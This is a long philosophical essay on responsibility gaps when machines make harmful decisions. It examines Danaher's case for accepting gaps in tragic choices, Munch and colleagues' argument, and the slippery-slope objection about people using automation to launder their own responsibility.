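# The slippery-slope objection to accepting responsibility gaps, and how to limit unwarranted delegation to machines

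## Responsibility gaps and the case for accepting some of them

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm for which no human is fully responsible, although a human who had done the same thing would have been. Responsibility normally requires some control over an event and some ability to foresee it, and the people who build or use machines that learn and act without supervision may have too little of either. Philosophers have discussed the problem since 2004, mostly using the examples of autonomous weapons and self-driving cars. Most of them regard the gaps as a defect and try to close them or to show that they never existed. A few argue that society should accept some gaps, because people who make hard decisions often receive blame they do not deserve, and handing such decisions to a machine would spare them. One worry about this proposal, known as the slippery slope, is that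 once society permits any gap, devious actors (people or organisations that delegate to escape responsibility they ought to bear) will claim the same permission.

### What counts as a responsibility gap

In a 2019 paper on autonomous weapons, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich defined a responsibility gap as a case in which (i) a "merely minimal agent" does something, (ii) no one else is fully responsible for it, and (iii) a normal human who had done it would have been responsible. A merely minimal agent can form beliefs, decide and act, but cannot be responsible for its actions. His examples include computer programs and autonomous weapons.

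Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, apply this definition to a government that plans a law giving money to people of modest means. The government can employ human officials to process the applications and decide who qualifies, or it can install an AI system that decides each application on its own. Suppose it installs the system, and the system turns down a family that the law entitles to aid. The system acted in the minimal sense, because it processed the application and reached a decision. By assumption, it is so complex and autonomous that the government could not reasonably have anticipated its response to every application, so nobody in the government is fully responsible for this refusal. A human official who had refused the same family would normally have been responsible. The case therefore meets Himmelreich's definition,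 even though the government chose the system and may well be partly responsible, because the definition rules out only full responsibility.

Matthias raised the worry earlier, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starting from the ordinary rule for machines. Whoever operates a machine within the manufacturer's specification takes over control of it and therefore responsibility for it. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible instead. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory doesn't fit this arrangement, because it changes its own rules in response to surroundings that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict. Matthias imagines a lift system in an office tower that learns the building's traffic by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting at considerable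 cost. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will settle at an optimum in the long run, but could not have predicted this failure. The failure is not a flaw in the product either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up machines of this kind or keep them and live with harms for which nobody can be held responsible under traditional ideas of responsibility. He thought giving them up was unrealistic, because simpler machines cannot handle tasks such as traffic control or automated diagnosis. He wanted morality and law to find a way to deal with the gap, but he did not think every harm needs a culprit. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, people blame nobody and society shares the cost, as it does through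 taxes and insurance.

"Responsibility" covers several things, and a machine can disturb some of them without affecting the others. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, reports a division from a European Commission expert group on driverless vehicles. In a culpability gap, no one can fairly be blamed. In an accountability gap, no one has to explain what happened, and in a compensation gap, no one has to pay for it. The expert group added two gaps that concern the future. One arises when nobody has a duty to make sure that a machine avoids harm, and the other when nobody cultivates a readiness to take responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the gaps a little differently. They separate the explanations that people owe one another from those that public agencies owe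 citizens, and they do not list compensation as a separate gap. In their view, the gap that Matthias described was a culpability gap.

These distinctions matter because an argument for accepting a culpability gap does not by itself justify leaving the family in the aid case without an explanation or its money. The government could pay the family out of a special fund and publish the grounds for the refusal, even though no official would deserve blame. It could also sack a junior clerk without explaining the refusal or paying the family.

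### Doubts about whether the gaps exist

Several philosophers deny that there are any responsibility gaps. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, offers a dilemma, as Danaher summarises it. If the harm traces back to some human, that human is responsible and there is no gap. If it traces back to nobody, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, then the demand for a culprit was mistaken and there is still no gap. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, connect this position to the philosopher Peter Strawson, who held that people's practices of holding one another responsible settle who is responsible. Tigard thinks those practices are flexible enough to cope with new technology.

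Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) reach the same conclusion by a different argument in *The risks of autonomous machines*. They hold that some of the harm machines do is blameless, and that where blame is appropriate, it is indirect and falls on designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators. In *Artificial agents* (2024), they explain indirect blame with the case of people who do wrong while drunk, who may have had no direct control at the time but could have prevented the mishap while sober. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argue that the real danger lies in "control gaps", in which an agent has less moral control over its actions than it should have and so exposes others to unacceptable risks. Himmelreich doubts that many cases meet his own definition. As Oimann and Tollon recount, he argues that a military commander who cannot control the particular harm an autonomous weapon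 does still controls the risk of that harm, and that this is enough for responsibility.

Part of this dispute is about definitions. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp count something as a gap only if blame would be fitting and no human can bear it. Himmelreich requires only that a human in the machine's place would have been responsible. A refusal of aid that nobody could have foreseen might therefore be a gap under his definition but an ordinary accident under theirs. Munch and colleagues say their argument holds either way, because if the sceptics are right, it becomes an argument in favour of blameless harm.

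Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI creates too much responsibility, rather than too little as others claim. Kiener is concerned with answerability, the duty to explain and justify oneself to the people one has harmed. He proposes that a person is answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but if he shrugged and said that the death had nothing to do with him, his disrespect would harm the family further. If an AI system were driving instead, more people would be answerable. Software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers, safety consultants and the vehicle's user may all have contributed, and all of them had a duty to guard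 against collisions. Nobody has the means to call all of them to account, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

The abundance Kiener describes is of people who owe an explanation, so there may still be a shortage of people to blame. He replies that once there is a fair and workable practice of giving these explanations, it is unclear what purpose blame would still serve, unless the explanations reveal that somebody was at fault.

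The slippery-slope objection matters only if responsibility gaps exist or people can successfully pretend that they do. If there were no gaps and everybody knew it, an official could not escape blame by saying that the computer had decided. But people who hand a decision to a machine to obscure their own part in it, which philosophers call agency laundering, may escape blame even if they deserve it. Kiener's abundance of responsibility offers little protection against this, because when a dozen people are answerable and nobody can pursue them all, each can point to the others.

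### Danaher's argument from tragic choices

Danaher's case for accepting some gaps, a version of which also appeared in WIRED, begins with tragic choices. In a tragic choice, moral claims conflict and none clearly outweighs the others, so every option leaves an obligation unmet. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, doctors had to decide which patients would get ventilators.

Some philosophers deny that these choices are tragic. One argument is that a doctor who cannot save both an 80-year-old and a 50-year-old has no duty to save both, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Another is that the doctor should save whichever patient is expected to gain more years of good-quality life, and then has no remaining duty to the other. Danaher answers both arguments with a comparison from Williams. A man who believes he married on a Friday, and then learns from the calendar that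 it was a Saturday, keeps nothing of the old belief. But a man who wants both a holiday in Aruba and a summer fellowship in New York, and chooses Aruba, may enjoy the beach and still regret missing New York. Williams thought that moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire, and that the doctor will still feel they failed the other patient, even with an excellent reason for the choice.

Danaher draws on the philosopher Lisa Tessman to explain why such conflicts should be common. There seem to be many values, such as freedom, security and health, with no common scale on which a gain in one cancels a loss in another. Each person is also unique, so helping one does not discharge a duty to another. Any public body that divides scarce money or time among people will face both problems. Danaher concedes that philosophers dispute these claims, and he falls back on a weaker one. It may be enough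 that a choice seems tragic to the people who make it, or that they are uncertain, because the burden on them is then much the same.

Danaher says people cope in three ways, each with drawbacks. Many deny the conflict, which he calls illusionism. For example, they say they care about climate change but take international flights, and they avoid thinking about the two together. Denial can help, since someone who brooded over every unmet claim might never decide anything. But it depends on suppressing the truth, and it can break down when the conflict keeps coming back.

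Delegation means handing the decision to another person, an institution or a machine. Two farmers who agree that they should divide a field fairly but disagree about what is fair can go to an arbitrator, so that neither has to force a view on the other. Danaher follows the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that the key function of legal institutions is to relieve people of such reasoning. But somebody else then carries the burden. Facebook's content moderators suffer from looking at offensive and often traumatising material so that other users don't have to. People who delegate too readily may also lose the ability to work out right and wrong for themselves.

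The remaining option is to take responsibility for the choice oneself, which Danaher calls responsibilisation. People who do this make the decision, admit that it sacrificed something, and live with it. Many philosophers admire this approach, and it does develop moral judgement, but it also exposes people to unfair blame. Observers tend to blame the person who chose for resolving the conflict in a way they dislike, even though the opposite choice would have left another serious claim unmet. With new technology, people may blame the wrong person altogether, as when they blame the user of an automated driving system for a crash and overlook the companies that own and control it.

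An autonomous machine can settle a conflict between moral claims without guilt or trauma, so a hospital that hands it an allocation decision gets the benefit of delegation without an arbitrator or moderator suffering in the hospital's place. But this reduces the burden only if people accept that no one is to blame for how the machine resolved the choice. If patients, courts or the doctors themselves trace the outcome to a human, and blame that person as they would have blamed a human decider, the burden returns. Danaher adds that much of the benefit comes earlier, when people stop thinking that some human has a duty to make the choice. Once they accept that no one has this duty, looking for a culprit afterwards makes little sense. Some philosophers hold that whoever chose to delegate a class of decisions stays responsible for the results, and if they are right, the argument fails at this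 step.

A lottery is a simpler way to leave a choice to something that feels no distress, as when sailors on a sinking raft draw lots. Danaher agrees that lotteries suit some choices, especially when the claims on each side are equally strong and time is short. But they do not suit a health service dividing its budget among hospitals and technologies, because the claims are numerous and unequal and have to be weighed. The case for using a machine instead of a lottery therefore depends on how well the machine weighs competing claims.

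A harder objection comes from research on fairness in algorithms. Several US states used a proprietary system called COMPAS to score how likely defendants and prisoners were to reoffend, and in 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that it gave black defendants false high-risk scores more often than white ones. The debate that followed showed that a scoring system cannot satisfy several attractive criteria of fairness at once. Designers of an algorithm have to specify the compromise between these criteria, which a human judge can leave vague. According to the objection, machines therefore make tragic choices more visible and make it clearer who is responsible for them. Danaher concedes that machines can have this effect, but replies that designers can also build opaque systems, which combine many considerations without showing how much each one counts, and that this opacity is sometimes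 an advantage in tragic choices.

That reply has serious drawbacks. Danaher also wants people to delegate only when they are confident that a system is reliable and engages with the moral trade-offs, and such confidence is hard to have when the system conceals how it makes them. Opacity also widens the gap, because no one can tell a patient why somebody else came first, in addition to no one being fairly to blame.

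### When delegation is warranted

Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices, and to systems that people have good reason to trust with the trade-offs involved. The argument leaves room for people to keep making hard choices themselves, since moral judgement needs practice, though how many they should keep will vary between societies and individuals. It also assumes that the machine feels nothing, which Danaher considered a safe assumption for the technology of 2022. Danaher accepted that the argument would not cover a machine that suffered over its decisions as a human does.

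These limits suggest that, in general, delegation is warranted when its benefits, including relief from unfair blame, outweigh what people lose when no human answers for the outcome. Otherwise it is unwarranted, whether the cause is carelessness or bad faith.

The word "unfair" reflects the restriction to tragic choices. A doctor who gives the last ventilator to one of two equally needy patients does not deserve blame, so it is a benefit if a machine spares the doctor that blame. Sparing a doctor who sells the ventilator is not a benefit, because that doctor deserves blame. This standard is stricter than Danaher's fallback claim about choices that merely seem tragic. Distress may be just as real in someone who only imagines a dilemma, but it does not make blame unfair. For example, an executive who feels torn between customers' safety and a bonus is not facing a tragic choice.

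Accepting responsibility gaps also has drawbacks. People lose practice in moral judgement, and society loses whatever blame and explanation ordinarily achieve. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe some of these losses. People who can regularly avoid blame have less incentive to work safely and attentively. Victims are less likely to receive compensation. People who have been wronged may find no proper target for their resentment, and either sink into helplessness or look for a scapegoat. Society can reduce some of these losses without blaming anybody. Danaher suggests social insurance funds, which would compensate people for serious and unforeseen harm without holding any individual liable.

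Most decisions in the aid case would not qualify as tragic. A family that meets the legal criteria has a right to the money, and an official who refuses it has made a mistake, because no competing claim justifies the refusal. The choice would become tragic if the budget ran short and the government had to choose among families with equal rights to aid.

### Being responsible for wrongdoing as a harm in itself

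Munch and colleagues defend responsibility gaps even where the machine has replaced people who would simply have made mistakes. They suppose, while granting that this may be unrealistic, that the human officials and the AI system make the same kinds of errors equally often, so that as many families lose out under either. With human officials, however, each unjust refusal also makes some official responsible for a wrong. Following the philosopher Victor Tadros, they argue that this is bad for the official. It can bring dismissal, lawsuits, the loss of friends and a guilty conscience, which are bad for a person whether or not they are deserved. They also claim, more controversially, that being responsible for wrongdoing makes someone's life go worse even if nothing follows from it.

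Since they cannot support that claim by pointing to consequences, they appeal to intuition. A parent learns that their daughter Anna and another person, Dora, are in hospital after a fight in which one wrongfully attacked the other, who defended herself. The parent would surely hope that Anna was not the attacker. Fear of punishment might explain this hope, so the authors suppose that the camera footage is corrupted, that neither woman remembers anything and that nobody will ever know who attacked whom. The parent would still have the same hope. It might express a worry that a bad character will get Anna into trouble later, so in the last version both women die, and only the parent ever finds evidence of who the attacker was. They think the parent still has reason to hope that it was not Anna.

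The example is fairly persuasive about deliberate attacks, but it applies less clearly to the aid office. An official who misjudges an application on poor information has not set out to harm anyone, and the mistake presumably takes much less away from the official's own life.

Munch and colleagues' argument also applies to cases that Danaher's does not cover. In another of their examples, Smith and Jones screen job applications for a large company, and both consistently reject black applicants because of their skin colour. Smith enjoys it, and Jones does it out of habit. Neither faces a dilemma or feels any distress, so Danaher's argument gives no reason to replace them with a machine. Munch and colleagues think there is a reason, even apart from the applicants' interests, because the lives of Smith and Jones would go better without the wrongdoing.

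This breadth creates a difficulty. Danaher wants to relieve people of blame they do not deserve, but Munch and colleagues also count it as a benefit when people escape a responsibility they would have fully deserved. They mean that automation would stop Smith and Jones from doing wrong, not that it should be used to hide wrongs already done, but someone who delegates to avoid responsibility could cite the same benefit. Retributivists, who think it good that wrongdoers suffer, would not count it as a benefit. Munch and colleagues reply that even retributivists limit the suffering to what wrongdoers deserve, and that officials who had to work with misleading information might suffer far more than that. This is a good reply for blameless officials, but in their case it supports relief from unfair blame, which the test for warranted delegation already includes.

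If a wrong decision makes the decider's life worse, a right one presumably makes it better, and automation removes both effects. Munch and colleagues doubt that the two are equal in size. Suppose each right decision in screening job applications is worth +10 to the person who makes it, and each wrong one −10. Two right decisions add up to 20, and so do three right decisions and one rejection out of racial prejudice. The first record naturally seems better, which suggests that a wrong decision subtracts more than a right one adds.

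They then show that a machine can come out ahead even if the two are equal. Suppose that humans and machines alike get only 4 decisions in 10 right. Leaving sanctions and guilt aside, the average value of a decision to the human who makes it is

0.4 × (+10) + 0.6 × (−10) = −2.

For the machine the figure is 0, because nobody is responsible for its decisions, right or wrong. (The paper presents −2 as the total for ten decisions. It is the average for one, and ten would come to −20.)

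The paper calls such an error rate extremely bad and, fortunately, unlikely in many settings. By the same calculation, officials who are right 9 times in 10 score +8 on average, well above the machine's 0. If right and wrong decisions count equally, the machine scores higher only when the humans are wrong more than half the time. For officials with 90 per cent accuracy, a wrong decision would have to weigh more than nine times as much as a right one. Sanctions and guilt would raise this ratio, but an intuition about racial prejudice is weak evidence that ordinary clerical errors weigh close to that much. So for a reasonably competent office, this part of the argument may well favour keeping the humans.

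Munch and colleagues claim only a pro tanto reason in favour of a responsibility gap, one that other reasons can outweigh, and they say that it is consistent with avoiding such gaps in most real cases. If a hospital replaced all its doctors to save them from ever doing wrong, the doctors could fairly call this paternalistic, and many of them find meaning in the decisions they would lose. Munch and colleagues accept that such considerations may prevail. A government that had already chosen an AI system for its speed or accuracy could count having fewer human wrongdoers as a further advantage.

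## The slippery-slope objection, premise by premise

Suppose a hospital may let a machine decide which patients get the last ventilators, and nobody has to take the blame for the result. A director who wants to close an unprofitable ward could then hand that decision to a machine too, call it a tragic choice, and refuse to answer for it. Danaher concedes that there is "undoubtedly a potential for nefarious actors to dodge responsibility" in this way, and writes that people should do their best to prevent it. Those who press the slippery-slope objection go further and conclude that society should not permit any responsibility gaps.

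### Abuse, growth and habit

The objection combines three worries. The first is that people may abuse the permission as it stands, as the director does by lying about the ward, where no moral claims were in balance and the hospital simply wanted the money. The second is that the permission may spread to new cases, even if everyone involved is honest. A regulator that allowed machines to allocate ventilators may go on to let them rank patients for hip operations, and then set the budgets of whole departments. The third is that people who delegate their tragic choices may get used to it and end up delegating all their choices. Danaher himself raises this danger and credits it to the philosopher Shannon Vallor.

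Only growth and habit are slopes in the strict sense. LaFollette (2005), in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, reserves the term for arguments that an acceptable action will probably lead to an immoral outcome through a series of small steps, each analogous to the one before. Walton (2015), in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, illustrates the difference with two arguments against legalising cannabis, taken from the psychologists Adam Corner, Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford. One is that more people will get lung disease, which is simply a bad effect of the law. The other, that people will grow more tolerant of hard drugs and eventually legalise heroin, is a slope argument. Like the lung disease, the director's lie is a bad effect of a permission that has not changed.

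Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, uses the term more widely. He includes every case in which a decision a person might welcome makes it materially more likely that others will make one the person opposes. Abuse could count as a slippery slope under that definition, but the label matters less than the remedy. An inspector can stop abuse by exposing false claims, but cannot stop growth, because the claims it involves are true under the wider rule.

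### The argument in six steps

The objection can take this form:

1. Society permits some responsibility gaps, namely those that come from warranted delegation.
2. Outsiders cannot easily tell warranted delegation from unwarranted delegation.
3. Some people and organisations gain by blurring the difference.
4. The harm from the unwarranted delegation that follows exceeds the benefit of the warranted delegation.
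5. No affordable safeguard separates the two.
6. So society should permit no responsibility gaps.

The objector supposes that Premise 1 is true to see what would follow. The conclusion rules out responsibility gaps but still permits machines that don't create them. The philosopher Christian List, whom Munch and colleagues quote, would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if either the systems or their legal representatives are fit to bear responsibility for what the systems do. A hospital might meet List's condition by naming a doctor who answers for every allocation the machine makes, but that doctor would then carry the burden that Danaher wanted to lift.

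Outsiders trying to tell the cases apart will find some facts easier to check than others. Anyone with access to a hospital's records can count the ventilators and the patients who needed them. It is much harder to establish that no patient's claim outweighed another's, or that the managers had good reason to trust the machine. Managers can also create the shortage themselves. A hospital that bought too few ventilators to save money faces a genuine dilemma on the night they run out, and an outsider who looks only at that night will see nothing wrong. Two of Danaher's positions make premise 2 more plausible. He holds that a choice need only seem tragic, which means outsiders have to rely on the word of the people who make it, and he sometimes prefers opaque systems, which leave outsiders less to examine.

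Premise 3 needs little defence. An organisation that can persuade people that nobody was responsible may avoid legal damages, bad publicity and the dismissal of its managers. Danaher cites philosophers who accuse Facebook of trying something similar.

Premise 4 compares two quantities that are hard to measure. Only the extra harm due to the permission counts, since devious actors would go on blaming the computer under a ban. The permission adds harm only if it gives them a more respectable excuse or tempts more people to use one. Danaher argues that a truly tragic choice leaves nothing of comparable moral value to launder, because it is doubtful that anyone should have borne responsibility for the outcome anyway. That is a fair answer about honest delegators, but the premise is about dishonest and careless ones. The harm they do might be modest if the permission stayed within its limits,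 so the objection depends largely on the prediction that it would not.

### How a permission could grow

Walton sorts slope arguments by what leads from one step to the next, which may be a vague concept, a precedent, a causal process, or some combination. In a conceptual version, there is no sharp boundary between a tragic choice and a merely difficult one, so anyone who accepts a machine's decision with no one to blame in tragic cases must also accept it in difficult ones. In a precedential version, the regulator approves the ventilator system, and the next applicant cites that approval to ask for the same. In a causal version, the first approval changes costs, jobs or attitudes in ways that make the next approval easier to obtain.

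Jefferson, in *Slippery Slope Arguments*, draws a broader distinction between logical slopes, which concern what accepting one step commits people to, and empirical slopes, which predict what they will do. The conceptual version is a logical slope, and Jefferson reports wide agreement that arguments of this form are invalid. A speed limit of 28 or 32 miles an hour might save as many lives as one of 30, but it does not follow that driving at 100 is no different from driving at 30. Likewise, there can be clear cases of tragic and of difficult choices even if the boundary between them is blurred. But people may still act on an invalid argument, and so help to make the empirical prediction true. If officials treat neighbouring cases alike, the permission will grow, whether or not they have good reason to treat them alike. Walton notes that the philosopher Trudy Govier argued in 1982 that slope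 arguments can be reasonable.

Volokh argues that people who support the first step and oppose the later one may never change their minds and may still lose to others who want both. In his view, the obvious reply confuses these two groups when it assumes that people who can see the difference between the ventilators and the ward today will still see it tomorrow and can stop then. Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, add that early decisions alter the incentives of later decision-makers, who remain free to refuse but face greater disadvantages if they do.

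Walton's definition of a slippery slope is stricter than Volokh's. Whoever takes the first step must at some point lose control, without knowing beforehand when, and then be unable to avoid a catastrophe. His model case is heroin, which a user can give up at first but not later. Delegation to machines would fit this definition only in special circumstances, for example if a hospital had dismissed everyone who knew how to allocate care and could not replace them. As long as a legislature can withdraw permission to delegate, the growth of delegation is a slippery slope by Volokh's definition but perhaps not by Walton's.

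### What makes the next step easier

Several of Volokh's mechanisms apply to machines. The simplest is that one step lowers the cost of the next. He imagines a vote on whether to put video cameras on street lamps. Twenty per cent of the public oppose cameras altogether. Another 20 per cent want cameras but oppose face recognition and permanent storage of the tapes, and the remaining 60 per cent want all three. But 30 per cent of the people who like cameras think the equipment costs too much.

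A proposal for the full system would therefore get 0.7 × 60 = 42 per cent of the vote and fail. A proposal for plain cameras would get 0.7 × (20 + 60) = 56 per cent and pass. Volokh supposes that face recognition and storage cost nothing extra once the cameras are up, so they pass with 60 per cent. Nobody has changed their mind about surveillance, but the people who wanted only plain cameras have helped to bring about the full system, which they most opposed.

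A hospital's allocation system is like the cameras. To use it for ventilators, the hospital has to buy it, connect it to patients' records, train staff and settle the legal questions. Using it afterwards to rank patients for surgery costs much less, so board members who objected only to the expense will drop their objection. Volokh adds that experience lowers costs. A government learns from a small trial of school vouchers how to run a large scheme, and the trial reassures voters who liked the idea but doubted the government could manage it.

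A permission may also change attitudes. Volokh suggests that gun registration might lead people to see owning a gun as a privilege that the government grants. Similarly, if the law declares that nobody is to blame for how a machine allocated ventilators, people may come to think that nobody is to blame for anything a machine does. Danaher's proposal itself depends on a change in attitudes, because it relieves doctors only if people stop looking for a culprit. He needs that change to apply only to tragic choices.

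Demands for equal treatment could also lead to more delegation. Volokh points out that a court may require a government that has taken one step to take another, because stopping short would violate a rule of equality. If intensive-care doctors can leave painful allocation decisions to a machine, kidney specialists will ask why they cannot, and so will the housing officials who choose among homeless families.

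Volokh also lists administration costs among his mechanisms. If the law permitted gaps only for tragic choices, somebody would have to investigate every claim that a choice was tragic. Some people who would prefer no gaps at all might then choose a general permission over a limited one that is expensive to police and that organisations ignore. Volokh describes a similar pattern in drug laws. Some voters would rather keep marijuana legal, but once it is banned they want the ban strictly enforced, because they dislike contempt for the law even more than they dislike the ban. This mechanism can also reduce delegation, since a frustrated legislature may withdraw the permission rather than relax the limits.

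Political power may shift as well. In Volokh's gun example, burdensome registration discourages some people from buying guns, so fewer voters own guns and fewer oppose confiscation. Similarly, a hospital that lets a machine allocate care will need fewer people to do this work, and they are the people most likely to defend human judgement. Companies that sell the machines will also have more money to lobby for wider use.

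Volokh thinks the likelihood of these mechanisms varies from case to case. For guns, he finds only two fairly plausible, and in both, registration would make confiscation cheaper or legally easier. Lower costs are probably the strongest candidate for machines too, because they require no change in anyone's values. The predictions about attitudes and political power are more speculative. Even if the next step becomes cheaper, it is not always a bad one. Ranking patients for surgery, for example, may involve choices as tragic as allocating ventilators. The objector has to show that permission to delegate would extend to decisions for which somebody ought to answer.

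### The word "tragic"

Rizzo and Whitman explain how vague terms make slopes steeper when people reason from precedent. Suppose every case has a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is the clearest case for taking some action and 0 the clearest case against. Decision-makers treat two cases alike if their numbers differ by less than 0.1. They take the action in a case at 0.95, so they also take it at 0.9. They continue through 0.85 and 0.8 until they reach 0.1, where the action is plainly wrong. Each comparison looked reasonable, even though the first and last cases are not similar.

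"Tragic" is a vague term of this kind. The ventilators are a clear example of a tragic choice, but Danaher also mentions a donor who gives to a deworming charity and so cannot give the same money to a local homelessness charity. He thinks tragic choices are probably endemic in most people's decision-making. In Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, a reviewer of his paper gives asking a waiter what to order as an example of delegating such a choice. The reviewer was presumably being playful, but a regulator would have to draw a line somewhere between the ventilator case and the restaurant case.

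Rizzo and Whitman list four conditions that make slopes more likely, and at least three of them hold here. Decision-makers disagree about the underlying theory, down to whether any choice is truly tragic, and an applicant can appeal to whichever theory suits the application. The theory also contains vague terms. And it is hard to apply even where it is clear, which Rizzo and Whitman call empirical vagueness. A regulator who knew exactly what it meant for neither of two patients' claims to outweigh the other would still struggle to find out whether this was so. (The remaining condition is a field whose basic principles put little restraint on new theories, which may well describe ethics.)

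Sympathy could speed up the process. Rizzo and Whitman describe judges who would like to spare a poor defendant from heavy damages but fear that departing from precedent would hurt their reputations. The most compassionate judges make the first exceptions. These make it safer for slightly less compassionate colleagues to do the same, and eventually the general rule is weaker than most of the judges want. Danaher's argument appeals partly to sympathy for people who face terrible decisions, so an ethics board that has spared one exhausted doctor will find it harder to refuse the next.

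Danaher can say that his argument permits delegation only for tragic choices, even if it is sometimes unclear which choices are tragic. Munch and colleagues' argument has no such limit, because it requires only a human who might decide wrongly. They think it is especially strong where the risk of wrongdoing is high. Almost any office could cite this argument, since almost all make mistakes, and an office could even strengthen its case by training its staff badly.

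They do allow other reasons to outweigh theirs, but a regulator who has to weigh every reason has no fixed limit to enforce, and usually knows less than the applicant about which reasons are relevant. So anyone who wants to permit some responsibility gaps while resisting their growth has good reason to keep Danaher's restriction to tragic choices.

### Why slope arguments persuade people

Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011) tested whether people shift their categories in this way. As Jefferson describes the experiment, participants used the number of wild animal species in a region to judge whether it deserved the status of Outstanding Natural Beauty. Some decided that their region did not deserve it. When the researchers told them that an area with a similar number of species had received the status, a significant number changed their minds. In another experiment, participants assessed slope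 arguments about how to classify crimes for punishment. The more the first step resembled the last, the more convincing they found the argument.

The result about regions somewhat supports the prediction that approving one delegation changes how people judge similar ones. But the number of species made similarity easy to measure, and the researchers concede that it is harder to measure between moral decisions. The result about crimes concerns what people find convincing, which can differ from what is likely. Jefferson mentions American campaigners who predicted that gay marriage would lead to marriage between species. This may have seemed likely to people who found gay marriage deeply unnatural, but others saw obvious differences between the two. A person who thinks that a machine insults every patient it ranks will likewise see little difference between the ventilator case and the ward case.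 Jefferson advises such people to state their objection to the first step openly, since the prediction is then only an additional argument.

LaFollette thinks that people mainly use slope arguments to defend the status quo by making others fear change, and that it would be prudent to avoid them in moral and political debate. In 1846, for example, an American preacher opposed the abolition of slavery because black men might then become governors, legislators and judges. In 1792, Thomas Taylor mocked Mary Wollstonecraft's case for the rights of women by arguing that animals would have to have rights too. LaFollette also suspects that people turn to slope arguments when they lack the evidence for an ordinary causal claim. People don't call it a slippery slope when someone warns that a higher speed limit will kill more drivers, because figures support the warning.

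This charge has some force against the objection to responsibility gaps. A critic who focuses on what machines might lead to can easily overlook the doctors who already take the blame for shortages they did not cause. Refusing to change can also start a slippery slope. LaFollette gives the example of a couple who never go out without their children because they fear becoming neglectful parents, and so fall into the habit of neglecting each other. Similarly, a society that insists on a culprit for every harm may become more willing to invent one.

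The preacher correctly predicted that Black Americans would become governors, legislators and judges, but he was wrong to think this terrible. In the present dispute, by contrast, both sides agree that the hospital director should not escape blame for closing the ward. They disagree about how likely such escapes are and whether anyone can prevent them, and LaFollette is right that this calls for evidence.

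### The habit of delegating

LaFollette takes slope arguments about habit more seriously. He thinks a counsellor is right to tell a recovering alcoholic not to have even one drink at an office party, because each drink makes the next more likely. He treats this as one example of how people's past choices always shape their later ones. Delegating is also an easy habit to acquire. Danaher cites studies of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendations to save effort.

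A similar problem can affect people who are supposed to supervise machines. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), overseers who receive too many requests to verify an AI system's work may start approving them by rule of thumb. The paper suggests adding some friction to the process so that overseers have to think.

All of this can happen without a devious actor, so the premises about telling cases apart and gaining from confusion are not relevant here. Examining each proposed delegation may not help either. LaFollette distinguishes slopes from cumulative effects, such as the damage 10,000 people do by walking across a lawn that one person could cross harmlessly. A hospital might have excellent reasons for each of twenty delegations and still find that none of its doctors has made a hard allocation decision for years. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) makes the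 related point that delegation requires maintenance. People must still be able to shape its goals, object to its results and obtain remedies, and they need something to fall back on when dependence becomes dangerous. Danaher's advice to keep some hard choices for practice is sensible, provided that somebody tracks how much has been delegated overall.

The philosopher Thomas Douglas, as Jefferson reports, replies that if future generations will accept the outcome at the bottom of the slope, this is some evidence that it is acceptable. People who once opposed interracial marriage, for example, were wrong to fear that their descendants would approve of it. But the strength of this evidence depends on the later generation's judgement, and the worry about habit is that this judgement will get worse. Jefferson cites the forger Han van Meegeren, whose increasingly incompetent fakes experts accepted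 as genuine Vermeers. They compared each new picture with a group that already included his earlier fakes, and saw how bad the fakes were only when they removed all of them. People who have delegated to machines for decades may similarly judge the next delegation by comparing it with earlier unwarranted ones.

### From the danger to the ban

Danaher accepts that some people will falsely claim to face tragic choices, but he rejects the last step of the objection, from this danger to the conclusion that society should permit no gaps. Before anyone delegates a choice, he says, people should ask openly whether it really is tragic and whether the benefits of delegation outweigh the loss of human agency. If people can sort the cases well enough this way, without too great a burden, premise 5 is false, and the conclusion does not follow even if all the other premises are true. Volokh reasons the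 same way about the police. Some countries' police forces have helped bring about a police state, but societies run that risk because they need police.

The safeguard does not have to be perfect. Rizzo and Whitman examine several ways of resisting slopes and find that none is infallible, though some may make slipping less likely. One is a fixed line, such as a rule that the state may not execute a murderer with an IQ of 70 or below. It saves courts from arguing about what counts as intellectual disability, but lawyers can still challenge the line by asking why it is not 69. Another is to consider a rule's purpose. A judge who knows that a park bans vehicles to protect pedestrians will not apply the ban to a toy car. This works less well when the purpose is vague, as "sparing people unfair blame" may be.

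A presumption is perhaps more promising. The rule holds unless the person who wants an exception proves that one is due, and an exception does not necessarily set a precedent. Applied to machines, this would mean that some human answers for each outcome unless the delegator can prove that the choice was tragic. The delegator could not succeed just by showing that the case hardly differs from the last one, which is the comparison that keeps a slippery slope going. Rizzo and Whitman warn that the protection disappears if decision-makers start to treat exceptions as precedents.

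A dependable limit could also reduce what Volokh calls "slippery slope inefficiency", in which people reject a policy they like because they fear what it will lead to. If a constitution protected a right to own guns, some opponents of confiscation could vote for gun registration without fearing that it would lead to confiscation. In the same way, some people who oppose every responsibility gap might accept a few if they were confident that the hospital director could not claim one.

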